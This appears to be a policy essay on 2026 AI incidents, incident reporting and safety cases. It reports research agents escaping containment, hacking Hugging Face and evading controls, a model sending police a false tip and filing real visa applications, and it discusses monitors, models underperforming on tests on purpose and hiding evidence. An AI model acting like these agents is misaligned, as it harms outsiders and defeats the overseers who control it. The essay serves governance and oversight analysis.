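OpenAI responded quickly once it knew what had happened. It stopped the hacking tests on July 20, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

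OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes the new rules. Monitors must now watch all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tool use by a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach. If the monitors detect a likely violation of an important security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

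The 30-minute rule is probably the most important change, because it means a test stops, rather than continues, when staff are unsure. On June 27 the responders saw no need to stop, so the test went on. Under the new rule they would have had to prove that there was no violation, which they could not have done because the agents were misbehaving. The rule also causes fairly little delay. A false alarm that staff can explain in ten minutes doesn't interrupt the test, so OpenAI loses time mainly on alarms that nobody can explain.

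Monitoring is more expensive than investigating the breach was. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it watches. If running them cost $100 million a year in computing, monitoring would add $20 million. Experts estimate that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the breach cost $4 million to $15 million in total (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

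### The breach or Astra?

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had a second reason for them, a forthcoming model called Astra. On August 6 its staff concluded they could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On September 1 it confirmed the rating, making Astra the first model it had rated Critical.

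In this case, OpenAI's safety framework worked as intended. OpenAI had published the first version in December 2023, and a test result led it to slow Astra's release before the model had attacked anyone. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing the release of one of its models because of cyber risk.

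TechSpot noted in August that OpenAI had not said when its slowdown began, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, puts the start of the two-week pause in late July. If that date is right, the pause began before the finding about Astra and can't have been a response to it. TechSpot also wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI. Sanders posted it on August 10, too late to explain the pause, though it may have affected how the company presented its plans a week later.

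OpenAI's later explanations also fit the breach better than its remark to reporters does. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company wrote that it had paused training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident in order to harden our training infrastructure". Applying the three questions about reasons, past harm and what would have happened otherwise gives different answers for different measures:

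| Precaution | Main reason | Would it have come without the breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause, from late July | The breach | Probably not then | Reactive |
| Restrictions on Astra, from August 7 | Test results | Probably, since the framework called for them | Mostly anticipatory |
| Largest training run on hold until August 28 | Both | Perhaps for a shorter time | Mixed |
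| Required monitoring and the 30-minute rule | Both | In part, and probably later | Mixed |

The breach probably made OpenAI stricter about Astra too, because a company that has just had to apologize for its models hacking another company will find it harder to explain away a worrying test result. The breach and the Astra case were also partly connected. Astra took no part in the breach, but on July 19 a different model from the same family gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own internal services.

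OpenAI also used the breach to design a test for later models. It took the hardest problems from the hacking evaluation and added tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but by the rule of three, if there were 100 tests, zero attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 3 percent, and OpenAI runs far more than 100 agents.

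Anthropic's decision to pause some training does not clearly show that developers will slow down without incidents, because Anthropic had incidents of its own. In mid-August, the company said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September, it had revealed that it too had temporarily paused some advanced training, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It had also reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three escapes, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

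### The second pause

On September 20 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search for information offline found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn notes that this was the first unauthorized internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing its new security measures in August. On September 25 the company announced that it was again pausing the training of its most advanced models.

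The second incident was much less serious than the first, and OpenAI responded to it much faster. Monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报. In July, the company took a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Although OpenAI had become much better at detecting escapes, it still did not prevent this one, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed.

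The pause lasted about four weeks, twice as long as the first. During that time, OpenAI rebuilt its test environments to work offline and used its strongest models to attack them, as it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on October 24.

The second pause was reactive, but it shows OpenAI had learned something. In June, staff had let a test continue after agents broke the rules, whereas in September the company stopped training its best models because one agent had talked to a chatbot. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company also said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

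OpenAI had taken smaller steps of this kind before. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before it disclosed the breach, describes how staff gave a few colleagues access to a model built for very long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that their tests had missed, suspended access, and used the failures to write better tests. OpenAI could therefore learn from a small failure when the people who saw it could also stop the work.

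### What governments did

After Hugging Face and OpenAI had both publicly disclosed the breach, politicians and officials responded mostly with proposals and requests for information.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Binding in December? |
|---|---|---|
| By early August | The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives | No |
| Late August | Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena | Yes, but only for evidence |
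| Late August | Other state attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep its documents | A request |
| Late September | President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to share information on AI dangers | No |
| By November | The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents | It can demand answers under the AI Act |

Within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, a news story about the restrictions on Astra, reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls*, already had a section on what the kill switch bill would do. That speed fits Kingdon's advice to have a proposal ready before a policy window opens. But to become law, a bill needs a majority in both houses and usually the president's signature. Trump told reporters in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

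The state investigations could eventually matter more, because investigators can subpoena emails and internal warnings that a company would not publish. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported Alabama's subpoena the same week OpenAI published its technical report. If a court later found that OpenAI had ignored clear warnings, other developers would have a financial reason to take warnings more seriously. The antitrust suit over a slowdown puts the opposite pressure on developers.

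None of these measures required a developer to change how it tests models. At the end of November, Amodei was still asking Congress to let the government block dangerous training. The binding steps officials took relied on existing powers, as in the thalidomide case and the June export-control order.

The breach also exposed a gap in rules legislators had written in advance. Many of those rules apply when a developer releases a model, and the voluntary federal framework gives the government access shortly before release. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. California's SB 53 covers risks from internal use, but the summaries it requires are due only every three months. The agents took less than a week to get from their test environment into Hugging Face.

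### Do warning shots produce lasting precaution?

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The day after the disclosure, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked whether the breach would finally lead to safety regulation. Commentators disagreed about how much people would learn from it.

The pessimists expected most people to carry on as before. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* observed that few seemed ready to acknowledge what the breach implied. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, predicted more incidents like it and complained that society was dealing with AI's problems "with afterthought, rather than forethought". Trump's response and the lack of new federal law support the pessimists' view.

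Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* was more hopeful. It called a public letter in favor of slowing down a major landmark, partly because the letter brought the leading companies and campaigners for a pause somewhat closer together. Events that autumn also give this view some support. OpenAI paused again for a much smaller incident, and Anthropic delayed a training run in November without citing any incident.

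People disagree partly about what the breach revealed. If the problem was weak security around the tests, OpenAI can fix it with better containment and monitoring. But those measures would help only temporarily if the problem was that its models will break rules and attack strangers to get a higher score, because the next model will be better at evading them. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it is not. OpenAI also announced that it is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

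Closing the hole that the agents used in July was like banning diethylene glycol, and it left open a different hole that an agent found in September. Monitoring everything a capable model does with tools is closer to the safety requirement in the 1938 drug act, because it can catch failures that nobody predicted, and it did catch the September escape. But companies had to obey the act, while OpenAI can drop its monitoring rule at any time.

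The breach was a fairly informative warning shot, because the agents evaded controls and worked together against their developer's wishes, which is much of what people mean by losing control of AI. Nobody knows whether people have enough time to act on the warning before something worse happens. OpenAI treated the breach as a near-disaster, but the US president did not.

Whether OpenAI stays cautious will depend partly on how it responds to a long period without incidents. Rocket makers kept most of what they learned from a failure for several years, but unlike OpenAI, they did not have to spend a fifth more on computing while competitors tried to overtake them. After a year without escapes, OpenAI's managers will find it hard to tell whether the monitoring is working or is no longer needed.

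## How incident and near-miss reporting allows learning from smaller harms

An airline, a hospital or an AI company can learn from a small failure only if news of it reaches someone who can act. Someone has to notice the failure and report it outside their team. An investigator has to find the cause, and an analyst has to compare the event with others to see whether it was a one-off or part of a pattern. Then someone with authority has to change a procedure, a design or a rule. If each step works four times out of five, only about a third of failures lead to a change, since 0.8^5 is about 0.33. At OpenAI, the process broke down between the team that saw the agents' messages in May and the leaders who handled the trouble in July.

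### What near misses add

Suppose an industry has 200 dangerous events a year and one in 100 ends in harm. That makes two accidents a year, so an industry that learns only from accidents waits about six months on average for its first lesson. If people report one in five of these events, investigators get 40 reports a year, and the first arrives after about nine days on average. By the time of the first accident, investigators should have about 20 reports to study.

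The advantage of near-miss reports grows as harm becomes rarer. If only one event in 10,000 ends in harm, the first accident takes 50 years on average, but the first report still takes nine days. Near misses therefore partly solve the problem that a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. They remain useful even when most people keep quiet, since the first report arrives after about three months if people report only one event in 50.

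Underreporting makes the totals hard to interpret. If reports rise from 40 to 80 a year, the danger may have doubled, or staff may have become twice as willing to admit mistakes. If managers earn bonuses for low counts, they will probably discourage reporting, and the count can fall even when the danger hasn't.

The calculation also assumes that near misses have the same causes as accidents. BP's Texas City refinery was recording few minor injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. Slips and cuts have little to do with what causes a refinery explosion. An AI company could similarly collect thousands of complaints about rude chatbots and learn nothing about agents that evade their monitors. People also have to treat a near miss as a warning, but they often see it as a success.

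### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA flight 514 were approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in bad weather. A controller cleared them for the approach, and they took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. They reported it through United's internal safety program, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

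The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which had no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants send NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it, sometimes phone the reporter for details, and remove anything that could identify the reporter. They alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards and put many of the anonymous accounts in a public database.

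The FAA promises not to use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns about a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license if the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days and has had no other violation in five years. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report their mistakes. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

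The evidence that this reporting prevents accidents is weaker than the system's reputation suggests. Fatal accidents have become far rarer since 1976, but engines, training and navigation have also improved. After the TWA crash, the FAA also required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Nobody can say how much of the later improvement came from the device and how much from the reports. The better evidence comes from individual cases, where reports have led to clearer charts and procedures.

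People report some kinds of events much more reliably than others. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. A bird strike can leave visible damage and usually isn't anyone's fault. But when a pilot misreads an instruction and corrects the mistake in time, the pilot may be the only person who knows about it.

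Reports also achieve nothing if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found 85 occasions in roughly the previous three years when a helicopter and an airliner there had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the records, but it closed the helicopter route only after the crash.

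### Learning or accountability

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, medicine and dams. Some systems are meant to help people learn from failures, and others to help a regulator hold companies responsible. Few do both well. People speak most freely to a body that cannot punish them, but if a regulator relies on voluntary reports, the companies that most need oversight will report the least. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of workers, alongside the official investigation of accidents.

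A July 2025 survey of AI rules found that only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, and China's rule was about illegal content. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that include such a requirement, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table compares six schemes, including the federal order on crashes of automated cars.

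| Scheme | What people report | Deadline | Who receives it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, police or another suitable authority | State officials; yearly anonymous summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | 72 hours | A new state office | State officials; the office publishes a yearly report |
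| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Mostly officials |
| US order on automated cars, as amended in 2025 | Crashes with the system in use shortly before impact | 5 days for serious crashes | The federal road safety agency | The public, with some details withheld |
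| Public incident databases | Anything a contributor considers an AI harm | None | Volunteers and researchers | Everyone |
| Federal guidance of October 2026 | Agents breaking controls, and near misses | Voluntary | Federal agencies and affected parties | Partly public |

Only the federal guidance and some of the databases clearly cover near misses. The compulsory schemes mostly require reports only after damage has occurred, which in the example above means waiting six months for a first lesson. They do capture serious cases that a company might prefer to keep quiet, but the reports may not be truthful. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the road safety agency left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

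At a workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, warned against compulsory reporting rules that set deadlines too short for thorough analysis or turn informal exchanges between companies into formal reports. It also noted in its slides, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), that a duty to report incidents is no substitute for being able to respond to them. Regulators can easily address the concern about deadlines by asking for a few facts immediately and a full analysis later. California already lets developers amend their first report.

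### What SB 53 has and has not caught

There is no public count of the reports developers have filed under SB 53, so the best evidence of how the law works is an event it did not cover. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not owe the legislature its first anonymized summary until January 2027.

At a hearing on August 10, 2026, an official from the office said that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill before its final vote, shows why. A critical safety incident is any of these:

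- unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, in the law's sense of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The breach injured nobody, so only the last definition could have applied, and officials evidently thought it did not. According to the committee's analysis, legislators had narrowed some of these categories to events that result in harm, in response to the bill's opponents. This removed some near misses from the law less than a year before a near miss of this kind occurred.

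SB 1047, the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to report within 72 hours any event that demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe, including a critical failure of their controls. This requirement would probably have covered the breach, though OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had increased. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the first one.

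OpenAI did tell European officials about the breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) finds a similar gap in American state laws, which do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence developers must keep. A developer could file a report on time and then delete the logs that an investigator would need.

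*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on November 18, recommends more incident reporting, compulsory outside testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, and refers to dozens of recent escapes from test environments. Most of these recommendations would need new legislation. A week earlier, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) had defended SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, while advising California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. By that standard the law's first year was disappointing, because the state learned about the year's most important incident from newspapers and OpenAI's website, the same sources available to the public.

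### The federal definitions

In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published a broader definition of what AI developers should report, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. A control incident is an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the rules, controls or security measures its operator set. These rules may be explicit or implicit, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

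The July breach easily meets this definition, and so do the agents that reached the internet without permission in May. Developers who followed the guidance would have had something to report two months before Hugging Face suffered any damage. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, because the agent is then following somebody's instructions. This distinction is sensible for studying loss of control, but a criminal who uses a model exactly as intended could do more harm than an agent that acts on its own, so other rules have to cover criminal use.

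The guidance also advises developers to keep agents' access to a minimum, run drills, and give outsiders a way to report problems. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that the guidance calls for logs that nobody can alter undetected and an analysis of root causes before work resumes. All ten practices are voluntary.

Many events might qualify. In CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), company researchers say that hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. If there were 1,000 and each took 40 hours to investigate, investigating them all would take about 20 people a year. That is a large staff for a small state office, but a very small one for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing.

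The timing of the guidance was probably a reaction to those escapes, but officials had begun the work before the events that made it urgent, as with the aviation agency of 1958. NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents on May 14, two months before the breach, with more than 400 participants, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. Claude sent a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule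 out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it only after Anthropic told them, and that they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

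| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| Late September | Anthropic notices it | About 65 to 75 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic tells the public | 83 |

At least four fifths of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report. Legal deadlines would not have shortened that part, because they generally start when the company discovers the event. If Anthropic had noticed the tip within a day and then used all of California's 15 days, the police would have heard by early August. If it had noticed in late September and told them the same day, they would have heard at most about two weeks sooner. For incidents like this, better monitoring would help much more than a stricter deadline.

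Anthropic disclosed several other cases at the same time. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, Hoefer writes, and the department processed none of them. Other Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers or got around restrictions on paid data. Anthropic described most of the behavior as "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

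These cases show the value of comparing small events. Together, the incomplete visa applications, the false tip and the hacked servers suggest that the models were treating real websites as part of the exercise. On their own, a few incomplete applications look like a glitch. If someone had noticed them in May and cut the tests off from live websites, the tip in July and the later applications would not have happened. In October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

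Nobody was injured, so none of this would have met the main tests in SB 53. Hoefer notes that the visa applications fit the federal definition of a control incident well. The tip is a harder case, because Anthropic had asked the model to invent tasks and had not forbidden it to submit forms. The tip counts as a control incident only if the model was implicitly forbidden to lie to the police, which most people would say it was.

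Anthropic reported the cases itself and briefed the White House on those that involved government agencies. The administration's new AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a Defense Department official in charge of designing a way for them to do so. Officials had apparently not settled on one before.

### Who notices the failures

Companies can report only the problems they notice, so how much they notice matters. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined this using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They narrowed 1,365 records to 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, excluding scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases outside the study's scope. They then used software to search the accounts for signs that someone had monitored the system, reported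 the incident or withdrawn the product.

The companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5 percent. The rest became known through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits. Among incidents serious enough to fall under the EU's reporting rule, 83 percent showed no evidence of a formal report. Companies recalled, suspended or removed the system in more than half of all cases, but usually after the harm and under outside pressure.

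The 5 percent figure probably greatly underestimates the share of problems that companies catch, because problems they quietly fix rarely enter a public database. If companies had quietly fixed another 1,000 problems, they would have caught 69 percent of the total. The study is better evidence about public failures, which outsiders usually report first.

Mumtaz and colleagues also found that 87.5 percent of the internally detected incidents showed at least partial compliance with the EU's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3 percent of the others. They treat this as a sign that monitoring may improve compliance, but warn that well-run companies may do more of both. A more basic problem is that the software counted how an incident came to light as part of the evidence of monitoring, so incidents that monitoring had caught were bound to score well. Many of the incidents happened outside the EU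 or before its rules applied, so companies with no report on record had often broken no law. Companies may also have filed confidential reports, which a keyword search can't find.

### Candor and lawsuits

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Suppose a company thinks a candid report would raise its chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit by 1 percentage point, while staying silent carries a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine, the most SB 53 allows for a violation. Reporting then has an expected cost of $500,000, compared with $100,000 for staying silent. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) think New York's law also gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports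 cheaper to file.

California's exemption from public records requests solves only part of this problem. It keeps journalists from getting a report from the state, but does not by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's own documents in court. Secrecy can also prevent other companies from learning. SB 53 permits officials to pass a report on but does not require them to warn other developers about a fault their models may share. Similarly, United's warning in 1974 did not save the TWA crew because it had not been passed on to them.

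Aviation law offers a compromise. Parties to a damages suit cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's official crash report as evidence, but victims' families can still sue the airline and prove its mistakes in other ways. A similar rule for AI would keep incident reports out of evidence without excusing the conduct they describe. Companies would still have some reason to withhold information, since plaintiffs could use a report to work out where to look for evidence, but less reason than they have now.

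NASA's system also takes reports from individuals, who may be willing to disclose more than their employers' lawyers would. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, and protects some employees who reveal a specific and substantial danger. An engineer who has only seen agents leaving each other strange messages has seen neither such an incident nor such a danger. A neutral body that accepted these accounts in confidence would be fairly cheap to run, but it would have to convince engineers that their managers could not identify them.

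### Failures no developer can see

A developer that publishes a model's weights receives no logs from the people who run the model, so even an honest developer can't report what happens on their computers. According to Matias and Zhang, researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang want hospitals, banks and others that use AI to report incidents, not just the companies that train the models.

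Wei and Heim describe how farm workers, doctors, poison control centers, laboratories and several government agencies all report pesticide incidents, because the manufacturer rarely sees the person who falls ill. Victims of AI harms often have more trouble knowing what to report. A farm worker with a rash can usually find out which chemical was on the crop, but someone who is refused a loan may not know that an AI system made the decision. Public databases accept such cases if somebody discovers them, though Wei and Heim note that they often lack the technical details needed to prevent a repeat.

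A capable model may also hide its own failures. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning can reward a model for misleading the people who test or investigate it, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimize this. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows it and may want to warn others. If an agent evades its monitors and deletes the evidence, no person has experienced the near miss, so nobody can report it.

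## How safety cases make developers argue for safety first

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Where the law requires one, the operator has to make the argument before using the system, so errors in it can be found before they cause harm. Incident reporting, by contrast, lets a developer keep using a system until something goes wrong, and it depends on someone noticing the incident.

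Requiring developers to show that a system is safe gives them a reason to study its risks. If a chemical plant may run until someone proves it dangerous, its owner has little reason to find out how dangerous it is. If the owner must first show that the risk of an explosion is below 1 percent a year, the plant stays closed until the owner knows enough to do so. A clean record is far too short to show this, so the owner has to explain how the plant works, what could go wrong and what would prevent it. This kind of explanation is closer to what Hobbes called science than to what he called prudence.

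Congress put the burden of proof on drug companies in 1938, and China has done something similar with AI developers. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could sway public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, according to Zhang and colleagues. Among other things, they must show that a model upholds "core socialist values" and respects individual rights. China has used this power mainly to control content, but its rules show that a government can require AI developers to prove things about a model before they release it.

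### Claim, argument, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular use. An argument connects the claim to evidence, such as test results. A good safety case also lists its defeaters, which are facts that would make the argument fail even if the evidence is accurate.

Suppose a developer claims that offering its new chatbot on its website for six months will not enable anyone without hacking skills to shut down a town's water supply. The argument has four premises:

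1. An attacker would first have to break into the water company's office network, and from there reach the computers that run the pumps.
2. The developer's practice network is much easier to break into than a real water company's.
3. Amateurs using the chatbot can't break into the practice network.
4. The test showed the most the chatbot can do for an amateur.

The evidence for the third premise is that all 60 amateurs who tried failed. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 5 percent, so if 200 people tried, ten might get in. The developer therefore also needs the second premise, that the practice network is so easy that even a 5 percent success rate there would mean almost no chance against a real water company.

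| Possible defeater | How the developer could check |
|---|---|
| The model did badly on purpose | Read its written reasoning, or train it on the task and see whether its score jumps |
| The testers gave it poor tools or too little time | Pay experts to get the best results they can |
| The practice network was harder to break into than it looked | Have professional hackers attack it and a real one |
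| Someone releases software that makes the model more capable | Repeat the test when that happens, and set an expiry date |
| A thief copies the model and retrains it | Make a separate argument about the company's security |

Engineers in other industries rarely have to worry about strategic underperformance on tests, because a pump doesn't perform differently when an inspector is watching. METR checked for this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming strategically. The review also found many instances of the model cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

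Even a careful argument can be too weak for the claim it supports. If each of the four premises is 95 percent likely to be true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95^4, or about 81 percent. The chatbot could be harmless even if a premise is false, but a 1 percent chance of disaster in that case would still make the overall risk about 1 in 500. That is far too high for a very large disaster, and running the same test on more amateurs would hardly lower it, because most of the doubt is about whether it was the right test.

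### Piper Alpha

Britain required something like safety cases for nuclear plants after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and for large chemical plants after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. Offshore oil platforms still had no such requirement in 1988. Instead, the government told operators what equipment to install, and inspectors checked that they had it.

On July 6, 1988, the night crew on the Piper Alpha oil platform started a pump that the day crew had taken out of service. They did not know that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve and covered the opening with a metal plate. Gas condensate leaked out and exploded. Neighboring platforms kept pumping oil and gas towards the fire, and many of the 167 victims died in the living quarters waiting for an order to evacuate. A consultant had warned Occidental, the operator, that a long gas fire could have grave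 consequences, but its managers thought such a fire very unlikely.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and published 106 recommendations in 1990. He thought the government's inspections of the platform had been too superficial to be of much use. He recommended that operators submit a safety case for every installation, showing that they had identified and controlled the major hazards and that the crew would have somewhere to shelter from a fire. Parliament's regulations followed in 1992. By the end of 1995, no platform could operate in British waters unless the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

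So safety cases, which were designed to make people think about disasters in advance, spread only after disasters had happened. The 1992 regulations were reactive, but like the 1938 drug act they were general. They required operators to look for every major hazard, not just missing valves.

### The Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Investigators concluded that leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot air pipe. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence, and both had signed it off the year before.

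In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors. He thought a careful one would have revealed the danger from the pipe, which had been part of the design for decades. But the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for over 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems handed over its work with about 40 percent of the hazards still "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified". QinetiQ, the company that was supposed to give independent advice, approved the work without checking it properly.

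The people who wrote the safety case relied on a clean record, which is the kind of evidence a safety case is supposed to replace. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but to make them short and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He also suggested calling them "risk cases", so that the writers would look for danger instead of setting out to prove safety.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

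Nobody has good evidence of how much safety cases reduce accidents. British waters have had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in the 38 years since, but if the risk of one had stayed at 5 percent a year, the chance of having none in that time would still have been about 14 percent. Britain also moved offshore safety to a stronger regulator in 1991, and operators fitted valves that could cut off gas to a fire. Any improvement could have come from these changes.

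Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill reported in 2011 that offshore workers had died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters between 2004 and 2009, although many of the same companies operated in both. Britain and Norway required operators to show that they had controlled their risks, while the United States relied more on detailed rules. But Europe also had better-trained inspectors and stronger unions, and many offshore deaths come from falls and transport accidents, whereas safety cases mainly address explosions.

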